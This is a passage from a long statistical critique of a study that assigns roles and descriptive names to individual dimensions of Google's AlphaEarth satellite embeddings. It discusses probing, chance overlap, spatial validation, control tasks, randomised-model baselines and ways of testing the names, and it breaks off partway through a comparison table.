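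A linear probe could predict this three-number summary from every layer, with an R² of 0.87 at layer 5. By the usual standards of probing, the network represents the summary. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the part of the internal state that lay along the probe's directions between pairs of cells. If the network used those directions, each cell's output should have moved towards the other's. The swap transferred only 0.23% of the difference in output, less than swapping three random directions did.

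The network still uses the information, since its predictions clearly follow the three numbers. The probe found where the information can be decoded, but the output stage apparently gets it from other directions. Different computations can also perform equally well. A simple method that looks up similar cells achieved 81% of the possible improvement in prediction but reproduced only 22% of what the network computed.

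The study also has an example of the opposite case, in which a network uses information that a new probe doesn't need. When Zhang and colleagues set the activity of every detected gene to the same value and retrained the probe, the network scGPT kept nearly all of its ability to identify cell types, so the exact values were almost unnecessary. But when they shuffled the values among the detected genes, performance dropped by about five points, which shows that scGPT does use the values.

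Their controls are also relevant to dimension 414. They built networks in which the labels identifying each gene were random on every pass and so carried no information. Integrated Gradients still assigned those labels 75% to 95% of the importance.

#### When the system reads its own dimensions

It is simpler to test which dimensions a language model uses, because its last step computes the next word directly from the final internal representation. Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of this representation in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with the matching half of the output layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama kept about 85% of its score and Qwen 99%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama fell from 76.4% correct to about 1%, and Qwen from 76.6% to between 1% and 5%.

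The gap probably arises because errors accumulate over the many decisions in a worked solution, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one. If the deletion gave each word a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-word solution would be free of errors only 37% of the time. Whether dimensions look necessary can therefore depend on the task.

A third result, on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, shows why the floor matters. Both shortened models scored exactly 50.07, whichever half the researchers deleted. A model that never answered anything would get the same score, because 50.07% of the questions in the test's development set have no answer. The shortened models kept at least 96.5% of their original score, but this does not show that they are robust.

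### Use when the embedding is a finished product

The public AlphaEarth dataset contains 64 numbers per pixel, but not the networks that took them as input during training. Google describes the dataset as "analysis-ready" and designed for tasks like clustering, classification and change detection, so users build their own tools to process the numbers. Whether a dimension is "used" therefore depends on which of these tools is being considered.

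The owner of a trained classifier can test whether it uses A64 by replacing the A64 values of some water pixels with those of nearby land pixels, without retraining the classifier, and counting how many predictions change. Some of the altered pixels will be unrealistic, as with any shuffling. The result depends on the classifier, so two agencies may use different dimensions to map the same lakes without either being wrong about the embedding.

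Tools that compare whole embeddings, by contrast, use every dimension by design. In the small example with four dimensions, the pond and the reservoir have a similarity of 0.80, to which dimensions 1 and 4 contribute 0.35 each and dimensions 2 and 3 contribute 0.05 each. Dimension 3 contributes 0.35 to the similarity between the pond and the wheat field, which makes the pond look more like farmland. Yet the rule "dimension 3 below 0.6" separates both water patches from the field. A classifier can therefore use a dimension to tell two patches apart even when that dimension raises their similarity score.

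In Maine, Mughees and colleagues classified 90.2% of pixels correctly by assigning each one to the class with the closer average embedding. This rule weights each dimension by the difference between the two class averages, so it ignores a dimension only if the averages are equal in it. Change detection can similarly compare a pixel's embeddings from two years. Someone who kept only A64 and A62 might notice a lake drying up but miss a forest becoming a field, and users often don't know in advance which change they are looking for.

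Outsiders could get somewhat closer to finding out how AlphaEarth itself uses its dimensions by building substitutes for the missing networks. They could train a new network to reconstruct satellite images from the embeddings, swap the A64 values of a water pixel and a land pixel, and see which parts of the reconstructed image change. A single network would show only how that network uses A64. If several networks with different designs all responded to A64 by darkening the infrared, the cause would more likely be in the embedding, but this still would not show that Google's original networks worked the same way.

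## Telling real overlap from chance overlap

If someone drew eleven lists of dimensions at random, some dimensions would be exclusive to one list and others would be shared by several, and a researcher could give each of them a role and a name. Chance could therefore explain the AlphaEarth roles in two ways. The links between dimensions and classes could be noise. Or the links could be real, but the pattern of exclusive and shared dimensions could be the one that eleven unrelated lists would show.

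### Is A64's link to water noise?

A64 reached the top two in 13.9% of the water runs, compared with 3.1% for a dimension with no link to the class. If the roughly 10,000 runs were independent, that gap would be about 60 standard errors.

The runs are not fully independent, because their regions overlap. For each run, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues picked a continent at random, found a place where the class occurs, and drew a rectangle around it with sides between 0.1 and 1.0, presumably in degrees. Ten thousand such rectangles, laid side by side at the equator, would cover about 37 million square kilometres, a quarter of the Earth's land. Mangroves grow only along warm coasts, so many of the mangrove rectangles must contain the same pixels, and an unusual feature of one stretch of coast can affect many runs.

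A64's link to water holds up even if the 10,000 runs held only as much information as 100 independent ones. In 100 runs, a dimension with no link to water would reach the top two about three times, while A64 would have done so 14 times. The chance of an unlinked dimension doing so that often is about three in a million. Because one of the 704 combinations of class and dimension might do well by luck, a cautious test multiplies this probability by 704 (a Bonferroni correction), which still gives only 0.2%. The scoring method also doesn't favour A64 for every class, since A64 reached the top two in just 0.4% of the runs for built-up land.

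The lower places on the long lists are less certain. For example, A03 is on the grassland list with a score of 0.055. The standard error of such a score is about 0.002 with 10,000 independent runs, but 0.023 with 100. With 100 runs, chance could easily decide which dimension ranks tenth and which eleventh, and one such swap can change a dimension's classification from specialist to generalist.

### Eleven random lists

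The study doesn't compare its categories with chance, but the published list sizes are enough to do so. Suppose each class draws its list at random from the 64 dimensions, keeping the actual sizes of 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 12 and 12. A list of size k misses a given dimension with probability 1 − k/64, so the chance that a dimension escapes all eleven lists is

(1 − 2/64)(1 − 4/64) … (1 − 12/64) = 0.256

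Multiplying by 64 gives 16.4 dimensions without a role. To find the chance that a dimension is on exactly one list, we take each of the eleven lists, find the chance that the dimension is on that list and none of the other ten, and add the results. This gives 0.376, or 24.1 dimensions. We calculate the rest of the table the same way.

| Number of lists | Expected from random lists | Found in the study |
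|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4 | 21 |
| 1 (exclusive) | 24.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 11 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 4 or more | 1.8 | 3 |

Exclusive dimensions are no more common than they would be in random lists. The study found four fewer than expected by chance, a difference of about one standard deviation (3.8). Eleven lists of the same sizes could contain as many as 62 exclusive dimensions if the classes used separate parts of the embedding.

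The same holds for individual classes. If water's two dimensions were picked at random, at least one would be exclusive to water 46% of the time. Herbaceous wetland has four exclusive dimensions, compared with two expected by chance, but a random list of seven would have four or more about one time in ten, and any of the eleven classes could have produced such a result.

A64's link to water is still real, but A64's absence from the other ten lists is unremarkable, because most dimensions are absent from most lists. The 20 specialists are therefore no evidence that the embedding is organised around specialists.

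The small departures from chance point away from specialisation. More dimensions than expected are on no list, more are on three or more, and fewer are on one or two. This would happen if some dimensions were useful for many classes and others for few. But the evidence is weak, because about one random draw in twenty would leave 21 or more dimensions on no list.

### Which classes share more than expected?

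If two classes' lists, of sizes k₁ and k₂, were drawn at random from the 64 dimensions, they would share k₁k₂/64 dimensions on average. Summed over all 55 pairs of classes, the expected total is 45.7, with a standard deviation of about 5.9. The published lists have a total of 56, and chance would produce a total at least that high roughly one time in twenty. This excess is largely the same evidence as the surplus of dimensions without a role, because the eleven lists have 81 places in total, so if they leave more dimensions out, they must share more of the rest.

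The excess is concentrated in a few pairs:

| Pair | Shared dimensions | Expected | Chance of this many or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland and shrubland | 6 | 1.9 | 0.002 |
| Built-up and moss/lichen | 3 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Snow/ice and moss/lichen | 3 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Shrubland and tree cover | 3 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| Bare ground and moss/lichen | 4 | 1.9 | 0.08 |

Only the pair of grassland and shrubland stands out. Among 55 pairs, we would expect up to two or three to have probabilities below 0.05 by chance, and three do. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the probability for grassland and shrubland from 0.002 to about 0.10. Without this pair, the total overlap is 50, about one standard deviation above the expected 43.9. Shrubland and tree cover, the pair behind A34's label "woody perennial", overlap no more than many unrelated lists would.

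If someone had chosen to test grassland and shrubland in advance, the correction would be unnecessary and 0.002 would be strong evidence. The pair is an obvious choice because the two classes have no sharp boundary, and a fresh set of runs could test it directly.

Overlap that isn't due to chance can still come from differences between grass and shrubs rather than a trait they share. In a region that contains only these two classes, identifying grassland and identifying shrubland are the same task with the labels swapped, so both runs will give high ranks to the dimensions that separate the two. Most regions contain more than two classes, but the effect grows as grass and shrubs make up more of the region. Leaving shrubland pixels out of the grassland runs, and grassland pixels out of the shrubland runs, would show how much of the overlap comes from this effect.

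### The choice of what to randomise

The calculation with random lists treats the 64 dimensions as interchangeable and unrelated. Research on genes shows that a similar assumption can fail badly. *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment* (Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito, 2021) examines a common way of attaching functions to brain maps. Researchers correlate a map, such as one of cortical thickness, with the activity of thousands of genes across the brain, then test whether genes with a known function, such as learning, score higher than genes picked at random.

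Fulcher and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 maps of random numbers. The average functional category was significant for 1.5% of the maps in mice and 1.0% in humans. When they also scrambled each gene's activity separately, this fell to 0.002%, so the real gene data produced more than 500 times as many false findings. Some categories were significant for over 20% of the random maps. This happens mainly because genes with the same function tend to be active in the same places, so when one of them happens to resemble a random map, many others do too. Published studies most often reported the categories with high false-positive rates.

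The remedy was to randomise the brain maps and keep the genes unchanged. The random maps have to be smooth, like real ones, because smooth maps are more likely to resemble each other by chance. This method is now routine. For example, *Network spreading and local biological vulnerability in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* used 30,000 smooth random maps for its test.

The probabilities for pairs of classes have the same weakness, because they come from the hypergeometric test, which assumes that every dimension is drawn independently. *A Cyclic Permutation Approach to Removing Spatial Dependency* applied this test to smell genes, many of which sit side by side on the chromosomes. Randomly placed stretches of the genome repeatedly appeared enriched in smell genes, even at a strict threshold, because a stretch that contains one often contains several. If AlphaEarth dimensions also come in related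 groups, two classes that share one dimension by chance could share several, and the probability of 0.002 would be too small.

Related measurements cause a similar problem, because those that rise and fall together tend to be associated with the same dimension. El Moussaoui and colleagues found that particular AlphaEarth dimensions were associated with several related satellite measurements, and concluded that the embedding is "not entirely unstructured". That modest conclusion is fair, but five such associations are not five independent findings. The researchers also warn against treating the associations as evidence of a unique physical meaning.

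For AlphaEarth, the equivalent of the smooth random maps would be eleven invented land classes whose patches are as large as the real ones but unrelated to what is on the ground. Running the whole procedure on these classes would show how many specialist dimensions appear when the classes are meaningless. Unlike the random lists, this test would preserve any relations between the dimensions.

### Would the same dimensions come back?

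The most important missing check is to split the runs in half and see whether both halves produce the same lists. The random-list calculation doesn't test this, since perfectly repeatable lists can overlap as much as random ones. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues recorded the importance scores, location and algorithm of every run, so they could do this check without training another probe.

Two random lists of 12 dimensions would share 2.25 dimensions on average, and two random pairs would be identical once in 2,016 draws. If A64 and A62 are the top two dimensions in both halves of the water runs, chance would be a very poor explanation.

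A dimension's role can change even when the lists are repeatable, because the role depends on all eleven lists. Suppose each list kept 90% of its members in the second half, and the newcomers came evenly from the dimensions outside it. A specialist would have a probability of 0.9 of staying on its own list and about 0.87 of staying off the other ten, so only about 16 of the 20 specialists would keep their role.

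The choice of split also affects what the comparison tests. Random halves would share many places, so they would mainly test whether there were enough runs. Halves from different continents would also test whether the lists depend on location. Splitting by algorithm would show whether, for example, random forests and LightGBM produce the same specialists.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels within each region before training shows what the procedure does when there is nothing to find. For AlphaEarth, the full probe could then only guess, with an accuracy of about 50%, and a probe using a single arbitrary dimension would reach 98% of that accuracy. The procedure would therefore produce the shortest possible list for a class that can't be predicted. A short list indicates concentrated information only if the full probe does much better than guessing.

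The association scores from shuffled runs would be more useful. They should all be close to 0.031, and if any dimension scored well above that, the method would be the cause.

However, shuffling is a weak test for anything that varies smoothly in space. Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, tested whether quantities from physics equations appear inside small neural networks trained to solve those equations. Shuffling a quantity across locations destroyed its smoothness, so every real quantity looked highly significant and the control was useless. They instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. For one term of an equation for fluid flow, a linear probe had an R² of 0.66 in the network trained on that equation and below 0.08 in 95% of the comparison networks.

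A better kind of fake label keeps some of the structure that a probe might exploit. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict which of 45 types, such as noun or verb, a word belongs to. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random type and used it wherever the word appeared. Because these labels follow no grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity index for single units.

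| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with 10 hidden units in place of 1,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy. But the large network memorises random labels almost as well as it learns grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about the embeddings. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which embeddings look best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0).

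The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as random labels for inputs and takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This description leaves out the main idea, which is that the control is informative because each word keeps the same random label in training and testing. If every input had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new inputs, and any probe that worked at all on the real property would look selective.

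For land cover, places can take the role of words. One could divide each region into blocks a kilometre wide, give each block a random label, and train the probe on some pixels from each block. If the probe labels the remaining pixels correctly, it is recognising places. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build such a control when position is the suspected shortcut. Its probes take internal states from different points in a language model's written reasoning and predict which ones recover a right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

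The study used two controls. The first gave all states at the same position the same random label, and the second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they had learned more than position. The land cover equivalent would be to shuffle labels among the pixels in each block, which keeps the amount of water in every block the same but breaks the link between labels and particular pixels.

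A high score on a control task does not prove that a probe is too flexible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on randomly assigned word types, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that embeddings carry the identity of each word, so a probe can use them to recover a random label attached to the word. An AlphaEarth embedding probably also holds enough detail to identify a place. A high score on random block labels would therefore not prove that the probe is too flexible, but it would show that the test pixels are too close to the training pixels.

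### Neighbouring pixels and held-out regions

Nearby places tend to resemble each other. This spatial autocorrelation can make a model look accurate when its inputs are nearly useless. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, tried to predict how much living material central African forests hold above ground, using 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables and measurements of 11.8 million trees.

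When Ploton and colleagues chose the test pixels at random, a random forest explained 53% of the variation. When they held out whole areas instead, it explained 14%, and beyond 100 km from the training data it explained almost nothing. A model given only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the one with all 36 variables. The variables had mainly indicated location, and their values alone were enough to place a pixel to within about 25 km. Ranking the variables using the random split would have made them seem to contain information about forests that they didn't have.

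The drop in accuracy under spatial testing varies. *Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk*, a study of a parasite in Peru, found that a random forest's accuracy for human infections fell from 0.89 to 0.73. AlphaEarth embeddings seem to be much less affected for many quantities. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) builds on Rahman's analysis, in which 14 of 26 environmental variables had an R² above 0.90. Holding out whole spatial blocks barely lowered R² on average, so the embedding as a whole is unlikely to work mainly by identifying locations.

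This reassurance doesn't extend to the roles of single dimensions, because Benavides-Martínez and colleagues took training and test pixels from the same regions. If all the water in a region belongs to one muddy lake, a dimension that follows mud will rank highly for water, and test pixels from the same lake will confirm that ranking. Such accidents should largely cancel out over thousands of regions, so they are a poor explanation for A64. They matter more for a class like mangroves, whose regions overlap. They also matter more for the cut, because they can raise the performance of the full probe and the small subsets by different amounts.

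Spacing the test pixels further apart within a region would only partly help. The forest measurements in central Africa stayed correlated over about 120 km, and the largest regions in the land cover study are about 110 km wide. Land cover can change over much shorter distances, but it would be safer to rank the dimensions in one region and test the chosen few in another.

### Adding columns of noise

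Other controls give the probe some inputs that are useless by construction. The Boruta method adds a shuffled copy of every dimension, trains a random forest on all 128 columns, and repeats this many times. A dimension passes if it scores higher than the best shuffled copy more often than expected by chance. This rules out that a dimension's MDI is only what the forest would give any column of similar numbers.

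Boruta would also treat overlapping dimensions more fairly than the 98% cut does. If two dimensions are near-copies of each other, both can score above the noise, whereas a minimum subset needs only one. Some of the 21 dimensions without a role would probably pass. But the test is easy to pass when there is plenty of data. In Maine, Mughees and colleagues found clear differences between cultivated and other land in all but three of the 64 dimensions, so nearly every dimension might pass the test for cropland. Passing would show that a dimension is relevant to a class, but not that it is specialised for that class.

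Knockoffs, a stricter version, are artificial columns that imitate the correlations among the real dimensions but add no information about the class. If a dimension seems useful only because it resembles a better one, its knockoff will seem useful for the same reason, and the dimension must score higher than its knockoff to be selected. The method can limit the share of false discoveries among the selected dimensions. As with the corrected importance scores, though, two near-identical dimensions may both be rejected, since neither adds much to the other. AlphaEarth's fixed embedding length would also make good knockoffs harder to build.

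### Untrained models

The link between a dimension and a class can be real without coming from training. For example, water is dark in infrared light, so even a network with random parameters would produce different numbers for satellite images of lakes and fields. Testing an untrained model shows how much of a result comes from the inputs and the network's design.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional scenes, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Correction would have removed that result, but other false findings survive it because their effects are large compared with guessing. Those effects disappear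 only when compared with a randomised network.

The proposed test runs the same analysis on B randomised versions of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In one experiment, probes used the layers of the language model BERT to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did clearly better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised versions. When the probes predicted word types, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers can still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers, but this result doesn't show that it comes from the network's training.

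*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with names for learned features. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. A language model described each item, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the item was active. For the larger models they tested, descriptions of items from randomised networks scored about as well as descriptions of items from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same when parts of the autoencoder itself stay random.

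Other researchers objected to the scoring more than to the control. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter explains that many items from random networks respond to a single word, which makes them very easy to describe. Another expects these items to be "qualitatively much worse". The results from Heap and colleagues partly support this. Items from randomised networks were active on fewer different words and did not become more varied in later layers, as those from trained networks did. The score did not capture this real difference, which is a reason to look for a better score and to keep the untrained comparison.

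*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues can partly claim this exemption because they say they are not trying to validate a hypothesis conclusively. But the exemption doesn't cover their advice that mapping teams select particular dimensions, because there they treat the dimensions' roles as established.

Outsiders can't randomise AlphaEarth, but they could apply the same procedure to raw satellite bands or to an untrained network that takes the same kinds of images. If these also produced a water specialist, A64 would still be useful for finding water, but its role would not be evidence of what AlphaEarth had learned.

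Another control, which needs only the published embeddings, is to multiply every embedding by the same random rotation. This preserves all lengths and similarities but turns each dimension into a blend of the original 64. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a related control in language models, a random direction that matches the typical spread of the internal states, to test whether any ordinary direction would have the same effect. For AlphaEarth, one could repeat the land cover experiments on 20 rotated versions and record the highest water score in each. If blends often matched A64's 0.139, the axis Google published would not be special. If none did, p would be just under 0.05, and the link between water and A64 would have passed a test that random lists and shuffled labels cannot provide.

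## From a role to a named meaning

The number of lists a dimension is on determines its role but not its meaning. To name all 43 dimensions that have a role, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues reasoned about the classes involved. As they describe it, the procedure doesn't use the values that a dimension takes for those classes, so the names depend on which lists the dimension is on and on general knowledge about land cover.

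### How the dimensions got their names

An exclusive dimension is named after its class. For each class, the study also gives a trait that could justify a separate dimension, such as the artificial materials and strong radar echo of built-up land. The 20 exclusive dimensions cover only ten classes, so some share an explanation. For example, A04, A11, A25 and A29 all stand for herbaceous plants in long-lasting floodwater, and the study doesn't distinguish between them.

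To name a shared dimension, the researchers worked in two stages. They first looked for a spectral, structural, seasonal or ecological property that the classes have in common wherever they occur, and named the dimension after it if they found one. If they found none, they searched maps, satellite images and published literature for evidence that the classes occur together on the ground. They put the common property ahead of geography to avoid names that reflect "arbitrary statistical co-occurrence".

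The study doesn't record which stage produced each name, but it is fairly clear in these three cases:

| Dimension | Classes | Name | Reason given | Probable basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A34 | Shrubland, tree cover | Woody perennial | Both have lasting woody growth, similar canopy texture and similar radar response | Common property |
| A53 | Mangroves, moss/lichen | Extreme conditions | Both consist of plants adapted to harsh surroundings | Common property |
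| A62 | Grassland, shrubland, water | Riparian mosaics | Open vegetation meets water along rivers | Found together |

A34 is the easiest of the three to name, because most people would probably say that shrubs and trees have wood in common. A53 is much harder. Mangroves grow on warm coasts, while the moss/lichen class is typical of tundra and of cold or very dry rock, so evidence that they occur together would be hard to find. The researchers settled on environmental stress, meaning salt for mangroves and cold or drought for lichens. Open water has little in common with grass or shrubs as a surface, so the meaning left for A62 is the places where they meet.

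### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the reasoning for A34 is:

1. A34 is on the lists for shrubland and tree cover for a common reason.
2. That reason is a similarity, so A34 takes similar values for shrubs and trees.
3. Shrubs and trees have lasting woody growth in common.
4. Lasting woody growth is what A34 follows, and not something else that shrubs and trees share.

These premises imply that A34 stands for woody perennial vegetation. A name like "riparian mosaics" refers to a common setting instead of a common property.

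A dimension can appear on two lists by chance. The mangrove list has four dimensions and the moss/lichen list has twelve. If both were drawn at random from the 64 dimensions, they would share at least one 57% of the time. They share exactly one, A53, so the overlap doesn't need an ecological explanation.

The name "extreme conditions" also fits A53 poorly. Satellites record light, heat and radar echoes, so AlphaEarth can detect stress only through its visible effects. These differ greatly between mangroves, which form a dense evergreen canopy, and lichens, which barely rise above the rock. If A53 tracked harsh conditions, one would also expect it to help identify deserts and glaciers, but it is on neither the bare ground list nor the snow/ice list.

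#### Opposite ends of one dimension

The weakest step is inferring that a dimension takes similar values for two classes because it helps with both. MDI has no sign, so a dimension can be on both classes' lists because the classes lie at its opposite ends.

One-against-rest tasks even favour such dimensions. Compare two imaginary dimensions:

| | Trees | Shrubs | All other classes | MDI for trees | Accuracy for trees |
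|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common trait | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Opposite ends | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |

The figures are for a single threshold at 0.1, with half the sample from tree cover and shrubs making up a fifth of the rest. On the dimension with a common trait, the threshold puts shrubs on the same side as trees, so each shrub counts as an error. On the dimension with trees and shrubs at opposite ends, the threshold separates trees from everything else, and a second threshold at −0.1 does the same for shrubs. This dimension therefore scores higher for both classes. If A34 also had trees and shrubs at opposite ends, the name "woody perennial" would describe nearly the reverse of what it does.

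In an intermediate case, trees might have an average of 0.3, shrubs 0.15 and grass 0. The dimension would then help with trees and shrubs and follow something like woodiness, which would support the name. The lists can't distinguish these possibilities, but the average value for each class could.

If a coin toss decided the direction for each class, both classes would be on the same side for half of the 11 dimensions with two classes, all three for a quarter of the 9 with three, and all four for an eighth of the 3 with four. That comes to about 8 of the 23 shared dimensions. The true number is probably higher, since similar classes such as grassland and shrubland should often have similar values. But some of the names that describe a common trait are likely to be wrong simply because their classes are not all on the same side.

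The study's naming scheme is flexible enough to hide the problem. Besides naming dimensions for traits that classes share, the study names three as gradients (A10, A36 and A52) and three as mosaics (A51, A61 and A62). A gradient suits classes at opposite ends of a dimension, a shared trait suits classes at the same end, and a mosaic suits classes that are found together. The researchers chose between these kinds of name without using the dimensions' values, so their choice of a gradient or a trait is a guess about direction.

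#### Classes that share neighbours

Two classes that occur together may share a dimension because the probe has to separate both from the same surroundings. For example, a region might be 70% forest and 10% each of grassland, shrubland and water, with a dimension that only separates forest from everything else. Half the sample comes from the target class, and the rest is drawn from the other classes in proportion to their area. When the target is grassland, a threshold on this dimension classifies all the grassland and forest correctly and misclassifies the shrubland and water, for an accuracy of 89%. The accuracy is the same for shrubland and for water. Someone who saw these three classes on the dimension's record might name it "riparian mosaics", even though it only distinguishes forest from other land cover.

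In this simple form, the explanation doesn't fit A62, because a forest dimension should be on the tree cover list and A62 is not. But a dimension with high values for both forest and crops would help separate water, grass and shrubs from greener surroundings, while doing little to distinguish forest from crops. It could therefore be missing from both the tree cover and crop lists. A62 might have high values where vegetation is dense and green, and low values for its three classes.

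Another possibility is that A62 has water at one end and open vegetation at the other, which would leave "riparian mosaics" without support. Google designed the embeddings to keep averages meaningful, so the embedding of a mixed area should lie roughly between those of its parts. If water had a value of −0.3 on A62 and grass 0.2, a river bank that is half water and half grass would have a value of about −0.05, much like a class unrelated to the dimension. A62 would then be useful for recognising water and grassland but of little use for recognising the places where they meet.

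Evidence that the classes occur together adds little by itself, because the study's regions are up to about 110 km wide and most areas of that size contain some water, grass and shrubs. A fair comparison would check whether classes that share a dimension occur together more often than classes that don't.

#### Which common property?

Even when two classes share a property and have similar values on the dimension, they usually share other properties too. For A34, the study mentions biomass, canopy texture, reflected light and radar response. The study also describes mangroves as "evergreen woody vegetation", yet A34 is not among the four dimensions listed for them. It may have ranked below the top four, but a user who reads "woody perennial" will expect the dimension to pick out mangroves too.

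A55 and A59 are the clearest examples of names that are more specific than the evidence supports. Both are on exactly the same two lists, bare ground and moss/lichen, but the study calls A55 "rocky sparse vegetation" and A59 "high-reflectance sparse vegetation". The published evidence would support the names equally well if they were swapped.

### Every shared dimension received a name

All 23 shared dimensions have a name, so the published procedure records no case in which the researchers looked for a common property or setting and failed to find one. That limits what any of the names can prove. Finding a name is evidence for a common property only to the extent that it would have been harder without one:

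Strength of evidence = P(name found, if there is a common property) / P(name found, if there is none)

The numerator is close to 1, but the study doesn't estimate the denominator. If an ecologist could find a name for nine out of ten randomly drawn sets of classes, the ratio would be about 1.1. Someone who had thought a dimension was 50% likely to have a common meaning should then raise that to only 53%.

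A name suggested by the study's class descriptions may not match any dimension the classes share. The study mentions the angular geometry of built-up land and the geometric patterns of cropland, so "regular human-made shapes" would be an excellent name for a dimension shared by the two, but no dimension is on both lists. It also compares the dense canopy of mangroves to that of tree cover, yet mangroves share no dimension with tree cover and share one with lichens. Water and herbaceous wetland also share none.

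The method produces some of these gaps. A dimension that follows tree canopy can't help a probe separate mangroves from a neighbouring forest, so similar classes are less likely to share a dimension. For the same reason, the researchers should have been more cautious about explaining A34 by the resemblance between shrubs and trees.

The explanations for exclusive dimensions are open to a similar objection. The study calls it "fully expected" that water has its own dimension, because water absorbs nearly all infrared light and looks uniform. The study's measurements show that snow and ice also look uniform, but they have no exclusive dimension. The explanation would have sounded just as convincing for snow, so it doesn't explain why water has an exclusive dimension.

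### The case for the labels

The best argument for the procedure is that it limits speculation. The researchers looked first for a property the classes shared, which made it harder to justify a name by pointing to any place where two classes happen to meet. They also relied on well-established facts about how surfaces reflect light and radar. A dimension that helps to recognise land cover must respond to something in the satellite data, and known physical differences are the natural place to look for it.

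They also offer the names only as approximations, although the names sound more exact. Somebody has to propose a meaning before anyone can test it. Similarly, *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* calls the analysis of single dimensions "a necessary first step".

This is a good defence of the names as hypotheses, but parsimony doesn't always favour them. The simplest explanation for A53 is that a list of four and a list of twelve often overlap by chance. The study also goes further than the defence allows when it recommends A05 and A27 for coastal management as "mangrove-specific dimensions". A coastal agency that followed this advice would be relying on an untested approximation.

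### Stricter checks

The easiest check is to calculate the average value of each dimension for each class. A34 should have similar averages for shrubs and trees, and both should differ from the averages for most other classes. The gradient names can be tested more strictly because they imply an order. A52 is called a "woody vegetation gradient" from bare ground through shrubland to trees, so its averages should come in that order or the reverse, which would happen by chance one time in three.

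Blind naming would show whether the sets of classes are more coherent than random ones. The 23 shared dimensions give 22 different sets, because A55 and A59 have the same classes. Each set could be paired with a random set of the same size, and ecologists who don't know the results could name both and say which came from AlphaEarth. An ecologist would need at least 16 correct choices out of 22 to make luck an unlikely explanation, since someone guessing would do that well only 2.6% of the time. Success would still not show that the names are right, because people would notice that grassland and shrubland go together better than most pairs, whatever the dimension tracks.

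To test the names themselves, researchers would need to write down each name, and what results would count against it, before looking at the values. For A62, they could predict that values are more extreme on river banks than in mid-river or on dry grassland. For A34, they could predict that values rise with vegetation height. Each prediction could easily turn out to be false, because it concerns a place or quantity that played no part in choosing the name.

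Benavides-Martínez and colleagues report none of these checks. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) describes a design that would help test the built-up labels. It covers 69 city-year combinations in 12 cities, ranks the dimensions by SHAP value separately for each, and uses 1,000 permutations to test whether the rankings agree between cities. If A09 and A35 have a general urban meaning, they should rank highly wherever a probe has to separate settlements from open land. A low rank in slum mapping alone would be harder to interpret, because much of that task is separating one kind of built-up land from another.

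### Comparing the names with physical variables

The correlations with environmental variables in Rahman's *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* come closest to an independent test of the class-based names, although Rahman did not design them as one. Using them requires matching the dimension numbers, and it is only an inference that the land cover study's numbers are one higher than Google's. Anyone can check this in the public code for the study's experiments and interactive dashboard, or by training a few water probes on Google's data and seeing whether A63 ranks first.

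The table shows the eight dimensions where correlation and the random forest agree on the main variable Rahman names. The last two columns give the land cover study's names under each assumption about the numbering.

| Google's number | Main variable in Rahman | Name if the numbers are shifted by one | Name if they are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A14 | Night-time surface temperature | High latitude and high albedo | Herbaceous vegetation systems |
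| A26 | Tree cover | Mangroves | Shrubland |
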